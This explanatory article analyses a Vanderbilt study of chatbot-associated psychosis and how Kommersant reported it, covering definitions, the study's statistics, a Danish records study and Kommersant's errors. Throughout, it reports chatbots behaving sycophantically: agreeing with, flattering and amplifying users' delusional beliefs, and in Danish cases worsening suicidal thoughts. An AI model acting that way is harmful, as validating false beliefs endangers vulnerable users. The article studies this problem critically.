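# Kommersant's October 2026 reporting on the Vanderbilt AI-psychosis study and the comment by Yandex's Alisa AI

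## What did Kommersant publish, and what is "AI psychosis"?

On 12 October 2026 the Russian daily Kommersant published three items about "AI psychosis", an informal label for psychosis linked to the use of chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that converse in text or speech. Current chatbots run on large language models, which compose answers piece by piece from patterns in the text they were trained on. Kommersant was reporting on a study of psychiatric records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which *JAMA Psychiatry* had published on 7 October. It also included a Russian psychiatrist's opinion and a statement it had obtained from Alisa AI, the chatbot of the Russian technology company Yandex, about the chatbot's own shortcomings.

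Kommersant is a national newspaper based in Moscow that focuses on business and politics. In print it often shortens its name to "Ъ", the hard sign that ends Коммерсантъ in pre-1918 spelling.

### The three items

At 16:46 Moscow time, Kommersant published the first piece, a sidebar on method titled *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), roughly "How the study of AI's effect on the psyche went". It quotes no outside commentator and explains how the Vanderbilt staff picked out records that mention AI and sorted 73 patients into three groups. The "AI psychosis" group had 28 people. The second group used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes, and the third had delusions involving AI but no confirmed chatbot use. The sidebar ends with the chatbot's role in the 28 cases, which ranged from worsening existing symptoms to triggering new ones.

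Kommersant published its main article, *Бот простит* ("The bot will forgive", 2026), twelve minutes later in its medicine section. The lead covers the study, a psychiatrist's view and the chatbot's comment in four sentences. The psychiatrist, Roman Suleimanov, an associate professor at RUDN University in Moscow, holds that a neural network cannot make a healthy person paranoid out of nothing, though he finds serious clinical faults in today's models. The lead describes Alisa AI as "admitting" to the newspaper that it has no mechanism to keep it from playing along with a user who holds delusional beliefs.

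Kommersant asked Yandex and Sber, the state-controlled bank that makes the rival chatbot GigaChat, for data, but neither replied. The request appears in the article right after an OpenAI estimate of how many ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the newspaper presumably wanted a Russian equivalent. The article has a sentence generated by Alisa where a reader would expect a comment from Yandex.

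The last item, published at 17:00, was a news summary, Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026) ("Researchers in the US described the influence of chatbots on the development of AI psychosis"). It reprints the main article's lead and chief findings and links to the rest. It calls Suleimanov only "a Russian expert" and omits Vanderbilt, the journal, and the fact that Yandex and Sber did not comment. Because it keeps Alisa's statement, someone who read only the summary would learn that the chatbot had "admitted" to a fault, but not that Kommersant had tried and failed to get a comment from Yandex, its maker.

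The main article's headline, *Бот простит* ("The bot will forgive"), is a one-letter pun on *Бог простит* ("God will forgive"). That phrase is the set reply to a person who asks for forgiveness, especially on Forgiveness Sunday, the last day before Orthodox Lent. In everyday speech it can also be a dry way of not quite forgiving someone. The pun suits a program that lets any idea pass, and it fits the lead, where the verb for Alisa's statement, *призналась*, can mean "confessed" as well as "admitted". The news summary's link to the main article loses the pun by giving the title as *Бог простит*, presumably because of a typo or a spellchecker.

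### Psychosis, delusion, hallucination, first episode

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality. It can occur in schizophrenia, mania and severe depression, and under the influence of some drugs. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, take their clinical definition from the current American diagnostic manual. Under that definition, psychosis means at least one of three core symptoms (delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech), often with a marked decline in how the person copes with daily life.

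A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds despite clear evidence against it. Hudon and Stip retell two cases from Canadian broadcasting that show the usual themes. A man of 47 became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory, after a chatbot had endorsed his ideas again and again, and contradiction from outside did not shake him. A man of 26 came to hold persecutory and grandiose beliefs about a simulation after months of intensive exchanges with ChatGPT, and he ended up in hospital. The word "fixed" does a lot of work in the definition. Plenty of people believe something untrue because a chatbot told them so, and most of them drop it when they see the correct figure or the real document. They were misinformed, which is a different matter. (The Russian for delusion, *бред*, blurs this a little, since in ordinary speech it just means "nonsense".)

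Evidence does little to weaken a delusion, and a distinction drawn by Hudon and Stip may partly explain why. They borrow it from phenomenological psychiatry, which studies how illness changes experience from the patient's point of view. They separate the felt sense that the world is real, which comes before any reflection, from the judgement that a particular thing is real. In schizophrenia the felt sense often fails, and a correction addresses only the judgement.

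In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an outside source, such as a voice when nobody is speaking, but in computing the word means a false statement that a language model produces in the same confident tone as a true one. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) uses the computing sense when it lists hallucination among the chatbot traits that may contribute to delusional thinking. It also lists sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In Kommersant, Suleimanov avoids the ambiguity by using the term "AI confabulations" for convincingly invented facts, which he says a vulnerable person builds directly into their delusion.

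Psychosis often comes in episodes. First-episode psychosis is the first time in a person's life that psychotic symptoms appear, and more than half of the 28 patients in the Kommersant story were in their first episode. Before a first episode, many schizophrenia-type disorders have a prodrome, a stage of milder changes that family and doctors may recognise only afterwards. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, this stage tends to fall in adolescence and early adulthood, the same years in which people use generative AI most. Some young people will therefore have a first episode during a period of heavy chatbot use even if the two are unrelated.

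According to the main article, patients in the "AI psychosis" group more often had a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis". Doctors use this diagnosis when a patient clearly has psychotic symptoms but the underlying disorder has not been identified. It is fairly common early in an illness, before doctors have seen how it develops.

### Where the label came from

Concern about the problem predates the term "AI psychosis". In August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial on the subject in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He had been trying out chatbots and, as he recalls in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions*, had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for people prone to delusions. According to the psychology news website PsyPost, he argued that chatbots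 seem alive even though users know they are machines, and that this dissonance could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially when the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases, so he used imaginary examples, including users who believe that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot or that they have worked out with ChatGPT how to save the planet's climate. He asked his colleagues to get to know the technology so that they would recognise such symptoms if they appeared.

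Reports did come, at first mostly in messages to Østergaard from chatbot users and their relatives, then in the press. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025) reflected the change in its subtitle, "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". Because these reports were anecdotal, Østergaard wanted three kinds of research: case reports by clinicians who had examined the patients, interviews with patients about their experiences, and experiments measuring volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they talked to a chatbot. He told Aarhus University that he was personally "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion was uninteresting until somebody had tested it.

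The Vanderbilt study is most like the clinical case reports on that list, although it uses notes that doctors had already written for other purposes. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the Vanderbilt clinicians examined their own records after noticing a rise in incoming patients with AI-related delusions. Until then, the evidence had consisted of individual case reports and simulated conversations.

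The origin of the term "AI psychosis" is harder to establish. It had been in newspaper headlines since the summer of 2025, before Hudon and Stip, two psychiatrists at the Université de Montréal, published their paper that December, and they treat it as an idea already in circulation. Oleg Lishchuk (2026) therefore gives them too much credit when he says they proposed the name in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* ("Patients with AI psychosis were most often experiencing psychosis for the first time"), his article for the Russian science site N + 1, published the day the study came out. He credits Østergaard with drawing systematic attention to the phenomenon. Hudon and Stip proposed restricting how the term is used. They use it "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label", meaning as an aid to thinking about the cases, and state that they make no causal claims.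 In their account, a chatbot is part of a person's surroundings and may affect how a psychosis begins or what form it takes, alongside the vulnerabilities that psychiatrists already know.

### Why it is not a diagnosis

"AI psychosis" is not in either of the two main catalogues doctors use to diagnose mental disorders, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM. The DSM does have an entry for psychosis brought on by a substance or medication, but to use it a doctor needs grounds for thinking that the substance can produce such symptoms, as well as signs that they began during or soon after its use. Researchers have a good deal of evidence that psychotic symptoms began during or soon after chatbot use, but very little that chatbots can produce them. A separate category could also be justified if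 these patients needed different treatment from other people with psychosis, or if their illness took a different course, but nobody has shown either.

Two months before Kommersant's article, Life.ru published *Россиянам раскрыли, как распознать у себя «ИИ-психоз»* (2026) ("Russians told how to recognise 'AI psychosis' in themselves"). In it, the psychologist Rodion Chepalov explains that nobody can get sick leave, a hospital bed or treatment on the basis of this label, and that doctors will record some other condition if there are grounds for one. Life.ru is a tabloid and Chepalov is not speaking as a psychiatrist, but he agrees with Hudon and Stip and with Lishchuk on the status of the term. His account also fits the Vanderbilt study, in which the researchers selected only patients who already had a recognised diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and then classed some of them under "AI psychosis".

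No diagnostic catalogue defines "AI psychosis", so its meaning varies. Olisaeloka and colleagues use it for psychosis that is AI-"induced or -associated", although "induced" asserts a cause and "associated" means only that the two occurred together. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* defines it more cautiously, as new or worsening psychotic symptoms around the time of AI use. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* has "proposed construct" in its subtitle and begins by noting that people with psychosis have been working the technology of the day into their delusions for more than a century. A patient who believes that a neural network is manipulating him may be doing the same, without ever having used a chatbot. This is why the Vanderbilt team kept such patients in a separate group.

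Kommersant's use of the term shifts in the same way. Under the main article's headline, the newspaper claims that contact with a neural network "can cause AI psychosis", which is nearly circular because the term already implies a link to chatbots. In the lead, it makes the broader claim that such contact can provoke *or* intensify a disorder. In the sidebar, it uses the term for patients whose condition got worse through their dealings with the bot and who had trouble telling what was real. The figure of 28 patients refers to this last group, most of whom already had distorted ideas that the chatbot then reinforced.

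## What did the Vanderbilt study find?

Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center studied how often chatbot-related psychosis occurred among their own patients and which patients it affected. Their main finding, reported in *Characterizing artificial intelligence psychosis in a large medical setting*, was that patients whose symptoms had worsened with chatbot use were much more often in a first episode of psychosis than patients in two comparison groups, though the numbers were small.

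### From 215,712 patients to 73

The team started with everyone who had received mental health care at the centre between 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, and 15 April 2026. Psychiatric News gives the total as 215,712 people. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?"), a Korean blog article that draws on press reports of the study, adds that they had 578,058 encounters with the centre, such as admissions and appointments.

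The researchers searched the records for AI-related words and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. They then read the remaining notes, because a keyword search cannot distinguish a patient who confides in ChatGPT from one who believes that an AI has taken over the television. According to Lishchuk, this left 187 encounters with 73 patients. The patients were aged 17 to 81, with a median age of 32, and about two thirds were men.

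The researchers focused on the first group and used the other two for comparison. The neutral users also had a psychotic disorder and used chatbots, so chatbot use alone cannot explain a difference between them and the "AI psychosis" group. The patients with AI-themed delusions let the researchers examine similar ideas in people with no recorded chatbot use.

The team grouped patients in the "AI psychosis" group by the chatbot's role, using four categories fixed in advance. A chatbot was an amplifier if it worsened existing symptoms by supporting distorted ideas, and a catalyst if it set off new symptoms in someone who had been well. It was a co-author if it built up a harmful story with the user over many exchanges, and an object if the delusion was about the chatbot itself. The scheme comes from a viewpoint article in one of the *Lancet* journals by the psychiatrist John Torous, the computer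 scientist Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, a member of a patient advisory board. They proposed it because the label "AI psychosis" can cover several distinct phenomena, according to Harvard (2026).

Finally, the researchers checked whether the records mentioned AI when each patient first arrived with psychotic symptoms. They used this to decide whether the chatbot had been part of a first episode, so the answer depends on what someone wrote down at that first visit.

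### Who was in a first episode?

| | AI psychosis | Neutral use | AI-themed delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Chatbot use in the notes | Yes, with worse symptoms | Yes, harmless | None |
| In a first episode | 17 (60.7%) | 3 (17.6%) | 8 (28.6%) |
| p-value, compared with AI psychosis | – | 0.006 | 0.03 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. The two groups of 28 contain 25 first-episode patients in total. If those 25 had fallen into the two groups at random, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8, in either direction, would come up about 3% of the time. For the neutral users, the same calculation gives 0.6%. This method, Fisher's exact test, reproduces the p-values in Lishchuk's account, so the team probably used it.

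The match also suggests that the researchers did not correct the p-values for the number of comparisons. They compared the groups on at least six characteristics, and each added comparison makes it more likely that some p-value will fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. A strict correction for six comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.008, and only the difference in first episodes between the "AI psychosis" group and the neutral users would pass.

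Two other differences had p-values below 0.05. The "AI psychosis" patients were younger (p = 0.02), with a median age of 27.5 according to Lee, and they more often had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis (p = 0.03). Youth and an unspecified diagnosis both tend to go with a first episode, so all three results may reflect the single fact that this group was early in its illness.

The groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts. This is a little surprising, since people in a first episode have had less time to accumulate admissions and prescriptions. Perhaps the records counted the admission for the current episode as a past one. The groups may also have been too small to show a difference. A gap between 8 of 28 patients (29%) and 16 of 28 (57%), for example, would give a p-value of 0.06 and could have been reported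 as "no significant difference".

These percentages depend heavily on a few judgements about individual patients. Each person in the "AI psychosis" group accounts for 3.6 percentage points, and each neutral user for 5.9. Reviewers can't always easily tell whether an episode is someone's first, because an earlier one may have gone untreated or been treated at another hospital. The next table shows how the percentages change if reviewers wrongly counted one, two or three of the 17 as first episodes.

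| First episodes in the AI psychosis group | Share | p, compared with AI-themed delusions | p, compared with neutral use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 28 (as published) | 60.7% | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 16 of 28 | 57.1% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 15 of 28 | 53.6% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 14 of 28 | 50.0% | 0.17 | 0.06 |

If one patient's result were different, the p-value for the comparison with AI-themed delusions would rise above 0.05. For the comparison with neutral users, it would stay below 0.05 with two such changes but not with three. That comparison is more sensitive to mistakes in grouping. If two of the first-episode patients were getting worse anyway and their chatbot use was harmless, they would belong with the neutral users. The shares would then become 57.7% and 26.3%, and the p-value would rise to 0.07.

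Errors could equally go the other way and make the difference larger. Even if half of the group were in a first episode, that would still be high compared with 18% or 29%, so the general pattern would hold. But the exact figure of 60.7% is not very reliable. Even if every patient was classified correctly, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 76%.

### What did the chatbot do in the 28 cases?

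ChatGPT was the chatbot in 15 of the 28 cases (53.6%). In 24 of the 28 (85.7%), the patient came to the centre's attention after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a well-documented tendency to agree with its users. Psychiatric News reports that the researchers noted this timing.

The timing of the cases is weak evidence against that particular model. About 57% of the study period came after the release, so an even spread would have put 16 of the 28 cases there, rather than 24. Rapid growth in chatbot use over the same years could help explain the extra eight, as could newspaper coverage of "AI psychosis" from the summer of 2025, which gave clinicians more reason to ask about it. If ChatGPT appears in only 15 cases, at least nine of the 24 later ones involved either a different chatbot or one that the notes do not identify.

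Sources agree that the chatbot was an amplifier in 18 cases (64.3%), an object in six (21.4%) and a catalyst in three (10.7%), but they disagree about the one remaining patient. Lishchuk and Kommersant's sidebar both list this patient as the only co-author case. In *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状* ("Interaction with AI may worsen symptoms in first-episode psychosis"), an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Liu (刘, 2026) says that there were no co-author cases and that one patient fitted none of the four roles. Lee, citing a Korean medical news site, says the same.

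The second version is more believable. A journalist is unlikely to invent a patient who fits no category, but could easily have put the one unplaced patient in the co-author category. Lishchuk's percentages also contain slips here. He gives 63.4% for the amplifiers, which looks like 64.3% with two digits swapped, and 4.6% for the co-author, although one patient in 28 is 3.6%. If the Chinese and Korean accounts are right, the Vanderbilt reviewers found no clear example of a chatbot and a patient composing a delusion together, the scenario many press stories describe.

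That may reflect the medical notes as much as the chatbots. A reviewer can identify an amplifier from a note that the chatbot "agreed with" the patient's beliefs, but identifying a co-author requires knowing how the story grew from one exchange to the next, which a clinician's summary seldom includes.

Seventeen patients were in their first episode, but the chatbot was a catalyst in only three patients, so at least 14 of the first-episode patients fall outside that category. The likely reason is the prodrome, the milder stage before a first episode. If it began before the patient turned to a chatbot, the chatbot amplified symptoms that were already there, although no clinician had yet seen them.

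The catalyst count is the least certain. Moving two amplifier cases into it would raise it from 10.7% to 17.9%, while moving two catalyst cases out would leave one patient, or 3.6%. The count seems more likely to be too high than too low, because reviewers could count someone as previously well if nobody had noticed or recorded the early signs.

The six "object" cases present a similar difficulty. These patients had delusions about the chatbot itself, which is close to how the study describes its comparison group with AI-themed delusions. The object cases differ in having a record of chatbot use and a reviewer's judgement that it had made things worse. Psychiatric News notes among the study's limits that the scheme as a whole has no clinical validation. Nobody has yet established that it measures what it is meant to measure, or that clinicians elsewhere would sort the same patients the same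 way.

### What does 0.013% measure?

The most widely repeated figure from the study is 28 of 215,712 patients, or 0.013%, which is about one in 7,700. Dolan (2026) bases the headline of his PsyPost article, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, on this figure. According to Lee, the Dutch psychiatrist Iris Sommer, who was not involved in the research, found the number of cases surprisingly low.

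The figure is the share of Vanderbilt's mental health patients whose notes led a reviewer to conclude that a chatbot had worsened their psychosis. It is not the risk to chatbot users, which depends on how many people use chatbots and how many of them become psychotic or more psychotic as a result. The study measured neither. Its denominator includes patients who had never used a chatbot. If half of the patients had used one, the rate among users would be 0.026%, and if only a tenth had, it would be 0.13%. The denominator also includes people treated for anxiety, depression or other conditions, although only patients with a psychotic diagnosis could be counted as cases. If, for illustration, one patient in twenty had such a diagnosis, the rate among those patients would be about 0.26%, twenty times the published figure. The study also leaves out people who became ill and never sought help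 or sought it elsewhere.

Under-recording pushes the figure down. For a case to count, the patient or a relative had to mention the chatbot, and the clinician had to think it worth recording in words that the search would catch. It would miss a note that a patient spends his nights talking to his phone. Among all the patients with psychotic disorders whom Vanderbilt treated in more than three years, reviewers found just 17 for the comparison groups who had used a chatbot for something harmless. The true number must be far higher, given how common chatbots have become, but few psychiatrists write down that a patient asked ChatGPT for a recipe. Of the 45 patients with recorded use, 28 had got worse, but this does not show that chatbots harm most psychotic patients who use them, because clinicians record chatbot use when it looks like a problem.

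Some of the 28 patients with AI-themed delusions may also have been using chatbots without anyone recording it. If all 28 belonged in the "AI psychosis" group, the count would double to 56 patients and the share to 0.026%. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, an article by Becker's Behavioral Health, mentions one Vanderbilt psychologist who saw seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the total that the search found across the whole centre in 40 months, which hints that the search missed cases, though the psychologist may be a specialist to whom colleagues send such patients.

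Wrong attribution could make the count of 28 too high. Psychosis often gets worse without a chatbot, and a reviewer who reads that a patient deteriorated while talking to ChatGPT every night may blame the chatbot for a decline the illness would have caused anyway. Under-recording is probably the larger error, because it can hide any number of patients, while wrong attribution can inflate the count by at most 28.

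A Danish team used the same approach earlier and found a higher rate. According to PsyPost, the researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes from the Central Denmark Region, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the notes belonged to nearly 54,000 patients and that the harm was mostly worsened delusions. Neuroscience News reports that the team found 38 cases and believes the real number is much higher. Those cases make up 0.07% of patients, about five times the Vanderbilt share. The two results are compatible, because the Danish researchers also counted harms other than psychosis, and clinicians in the two places may differ in what they write down. Still, a fivefold gap between two similar searches is a reason not to apply the 0.013% figure to any other hospital, let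 alone to the general public.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Vanderbilt figure is the same, but it covers patients over three years, while OpenAI's covers users in one week and includes signs of illness whether or not the chatbot had anything to do with them. Lee writes that the Vanderbilt researchers warned against comparing the two figures.

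### Why might early psychosis be a vulnerable time?

Sheffield, an associate professor of psychiatry and behavioural sciences at Vanderbilt, offered an explanation for the first-episode result. She told Psychiatric News that as psychosis begins, people have confusing, odd experiences and need to make sense of them. They are "hungry for answers", and a chatbot always gives one. On this account, chatbots are more dangerous early on, when people are still looking for an interpretation. If someone has only begun to suspect that the neighbours are sending signals, a chatbot's agreement may help settle what they come to believe. A patient ten years into schizophrenia usually has an explanation already, and perhaps a doctor who is familiar with it.

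This is plausible and fits the large share of amplifier cases, but the study did not test it. Nobody measured how eagerly the patients were looking for answers, or compared what first-episode and long-term patients had asked their chatbots.

The same numbers could also reflect how patients are interviewed. Lee mentions that a first episode usually brings a longer initial interview, so chatbot use is more likely to get into the notes. A longer interview would also turn up harmless use, which should raise the share of first episodes among the neutral users and cancel some of the bias. It would not cancel all of it, because a psychiatrist meeting a newly psychotic patient is looking for what might have triggered the illness, and is more likely to record that the patient spent six hours a night with a chatbot than that they asked it for a recipe.

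Age is another possible explanation. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and describes those as the peak years for the onset of psychosis. To separate the effect of age from that of a first episode, researchers would have to compare first-episode and long-term patients of the same age who use chatbots in the same way. The study's 73 patients, all from one medical centre in Tennessee, are too few for a convincing comparison.

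According to Lee, Sheffield has said the study cannot determine whether AI use brings on psychosis or makes it worse, and Liu reports that it does not claim that chatbots cause psychosis. But the group is defined as patients whose symptoms got worse through chatbot use, which is itself a causal judgement. The reviewers made that judgement case by case from other people's notes, and the statistics cannot confirm it.

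Chat logs would be better evidence because they would show whether the delusion or the chatbot's encouragement came first. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' logs with their treatment records, as UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes. Meanwhile, Sheffield wants psychiatrists to ask patients regularly how much they use AI and what for, partly because AI may be leading them to talk less to other people. If psychiatrists do, recorded cases will rise even if the number of people falling ill does not.

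## How accurately did Kommersant report the study?

Kommersant got nearly all of the study's numbers right. Most of its errors are in the surrounding text, and they tend to appear in the parts most people will read, the lead and the description that search engines can show under a link. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the figures in the last column of the table below. Kommersant's figures come from its main article and sidebar.

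| | Kommersant | The paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health patients at the centre | 216,000 | 215,712 |
| Patients in the sample | 73 | 73 |
| Age of those 73 | "average" 32 | median 32 |
| AI psychosis group | 28 (0.013%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| First episodes in that group | 17 (60.7%) | 17 (60.7%) |
| Cases involving ChatGPT | 53.6% | 15 (53.6%) |
| Amplifier | 18 (63.4%) | 18 (64.3%) |
| Object | 6 (21.4%) | 6 (21.4%) |
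| Catalyst | 3 (10.7%) | 3 (10.7%) |
| Co-author | 1 (4.6%) | 0 |
| None of the four roles | – | 1 (3.6%) |

Only the count in the co-author row is wrong. The Vanderbilt raters put no patients in that category and left one unclassified, as Liu reported in China. Kommersant therefore reported that a chatbot had built up a harmful story with a patient, although the raters had found no such case. The other three counts match the study's, but those also rest on judgement. The two raters agreed on 83.3% of the roles, and Sheffield decided the rest.

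The two wrong percentages are easy to miss because one is 0.9 points too low and the other 1.0 too high, so the four roles add up to 100.1%, which looks like ordinary rounding. Lishchuk's article, which N + 1 published five days before Kommersant's, has the same two figures and the same co-author case. Two writers are unlikely to make the same two mistakes independently, but both could have taken them from a third text, and neither article shows where the figures came from.

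Lishchuk calls 32 the median age, meaning the age of the middle patient when all 73 are ordered by age, but Kommersant's sidebar calls it the average. The true average is probably higher, because the sample included patients as old as 81 and none was younger than 17. The sidebar also says that 28.5% of patients with AI-themed delusions were having a first episode. The correct figure for 8 of 28 is 28.6%, but the error comes from Bergson and colleagues, who also give 28.5%.

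### 73 patients or 28?

The main article's page has a description for search engines that readers of the article don't see. According to this description, the study "identified 73 patients with AI psychosis", but 73 is the size of the whole sample. The title of Kommersant's sidebar page gives the number of patients with AI psychosis as 28, so anyone searching for the story could have found both numbers under the newspaper's name. The figure of 73 also conflicts with the article's own percentage of 0.013%, since 73 of 215,712 patients would be 0.034%.

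The same confusion appears in the article's text. Kommersant writes that the researchers singled out 73 people "who ended up in hospital after a conversation with artificial intelligence". Nobody had recorded any conversation with a chatbot for the 28 people with AI-themed delusions, and another 17 had used one for something harmless. Kommersant's wording would apply even to a man with long-standing schizophrenia who had once asked ChatGPT for a recipe.

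The 73 patients may not all have been admitted to hospital, either. Bergson and colleagues used progress notes, which clinicians write after outpatient appointments as well as on wards, and did not report how many of the patients were inpatients at the time. The mistake may come from the word "encounter", which Lishchuk translates as *поступление* ("admission"). In American medical records, the word covers any contact with the service.

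A careful reader would have had trouble correcting this from the sidebar. It describes all three groups accurately but gives the size of only one, so the reader cannot tell how many of the 73 had no recorded chatbot use.

### "More than half" of which patients?

Kommersant writes in its lead that more than half of the patients in the study's sample experienced delusions or hallucinations for the first time in their lives after interacting with a neural network. "More than half" is correct for the AI psychosis group, where 17 of 28 patients were in a first episode, but not for the whole sample, where the figure was 28 of 73, or 38%. Even excluding patients with no recorded chatbot use, the share was 20 of 45, or 44%.

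The Vanderbilt team found that the AI psychosis group differed from the other two groups, and the error also removes that comparison. Someone who believes that most of the sample were in a first episode has no reason to connect first episodes with harmful chatbot use in particular.

Further down, the main article correctly reports 17 of the 28 patients in the group, and the sidebar gives the shares in the other two groups. The news summary repeats the faulty lead, then gives the correct count two paragraphs later. Kommersant evidently had the right numbers and introduced the error when condensing them into a lead.

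### Did the symptoms come after the chatbot?

The word "after" in that sentence is also a problem. Bergson and colleagues defined a first episode by what clinicians noted at the first visit. Both the chatbot use and the symptoms had begun by then, and either could have come first. The raters blamed a chatbot for setting off the symptoms only in the three catalyst cases, so they did not do so for at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients.

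Kommersant could defend "after" as a statement about time alone. Chatbots were in common use by 2024, and some of these patients had no doubt tried one before they had any symptoms. But the researchers did not date the patients' first chatbot conversations or first symptoms, so Kommersant could not have got the order of events from them. Most readers will also take "after" to mean "because of", especially under a subheading stating that contact with a neural network can cause AI psychosis. The study does not show whether it can do so in a healthy person, and the Vanderbilt team write that their design "cannot establish causation".

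The main article contradicts its own lead on this point. Kommersant writes in its account of the four roles that in most cases the AI reinforced ideas that were already distorted.

### Younger than whom?

Kommersant adds that people with AI psychosis were younger than patients in the other groups and more often had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis. Each statement is true of only one comparison. The median age was 27.5 in the AI psychosis group and 36.5 among patients with AI-themed delusions, a statistically significant difference, but it was only 29 among the neutral users.

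Eight of the 28 AI psychosis patients were diagnosed with unspecified psychosis, compared with none of the 17 neutral users, and the difference remained significant (p = 0.03) after correction for multiple comparisons. But the diagnosis was more common among the patients with AI-themed delusions, 14 of whom had it out of 28. Lishchuk does not say which group the AI psychosis patients were compared with. This omission makes unspecified psychosis look like a mark of chatbot-related illness, which the full table does not support.

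Kommersant also says that the patients with AI psychosis did not differ from the rest on "classic risk factors" (the number of hospitalisations, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs and suicide attempts). Because the preceding lines are about all the patients who received mental health care at the centre, "the rest" sounds like the other 215,000. But the comparison was with the 45 other people in the sample, all of whom had a psychotic disorder. The three measures are also records of past illness and treatment rather than risk factors in the usual sense, such as a family history of psychosis or heavy cannabis use.

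"Did not differ" is too strong as well. Bergson and colleagues write that the groups did not differ *significantly*, and the actual gaps are fairly wide:

| | AI psychosis | Neutral use | AI-themed delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric hospitalisation | 16 of 28 (57%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| Past suicide attempt | 5 of 28 (18%) | 7 of 17 (41%) | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| Past psychiatric medication | 25 of 28 (89%) | 16 of 17 (94%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

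The first two rows suggest that the AI psychosis patients had somewhat lighter psychiatric histories, as expected for people early in an illness. The prescriptions in the third row are a reason not to assume that these patients were new to psychiatric care, although some of the prescriptions may date from the episode that brought them in.

### Was it the first large-scale study?

Kommersant calls the Vanderbilt work the first large-scale study of AI psychosis and writes that evidence had previously been limited to individual clinical cases. The researchers claim less. They describe the existing evidence in their paper as primarily case reports, viewpoints and simulated experiments, and also mention a published analysis from Denmark. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they wrote that "few systematic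 analyses exist".

For the Danish analysis, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, the psychiatrist who had warned of the risk in 2023, searched patient records. They posted the study as a preprint in November 2025, almost eleven months before the Vanderbilt paper came out, and later published it in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*. Petrova (2026) describes the method in *AI and mental health*. The records came from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which treat inpatients, outpatients and emergencies from a population of about 1.4 million. The team got its list of misspelt search terms by asking ChatGPT for the most common misspellings of its name, and the search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and settled each disagreement by consensus.

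| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 – June 2025 | December 2022 – April 2026 |
| Patients | nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Material | over 10 million notes | 578,058 records |
| Cases of harm | 38, including 11 of worsened delusions | 28 of worsened psychosis |

Vanderbilt had four times as many patients as the Danish study, but few people would call the Danish search of ten million notes small. It would be accurate to call the Vanderbilt study the first of a narrower kind. The Danish team counted many kinds of harm, while the Vanderbilt team compared people who develop AI psychosis with other psychotic patients to learn what distinguishes them.

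Kommersant did not mention the Danish study, which would have given its readers an independent check on the 0.013% figure. The closest match to the Vanderbilt group is the 11 Danish patients whose delusions worsened. They make up about 0.02% of all patients in the Danish study, roughly one and a half times the Vanderbilt share, and chance could easily produce that difference with so few cases. Counting all 38 Danish cases gives a rate about five times higher than Vanderbilt's, but many of those patients had problems other than delusions. In six cases the chatbot appeared to worsen suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about methods of self-injury, and five patients with eating disorders had used it to fixate on calories. A few had worse mania or used the chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

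Both rates could be inaccurate even though they agree, because both teams relied on what clinicians happened to write down. According to Petrova, the Danish team also recorded chatbot use that seemed to help, for which the Vanderbilt scheme has no category. Thirty-two patients had used a chatbot to understand their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for companionship, and another 20 had used one for practical tasks.

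Kommersant's opening claim, that American psychiatrists have "for the first time described in detail" cases of AI psychosis, is even less accurate. The paper is a short statistical report that describes no individual patient. Detailed descriptions already existed, and the Vanderbilt team cite one, a 2025 case report by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues on a patient with new-onset psychosis.

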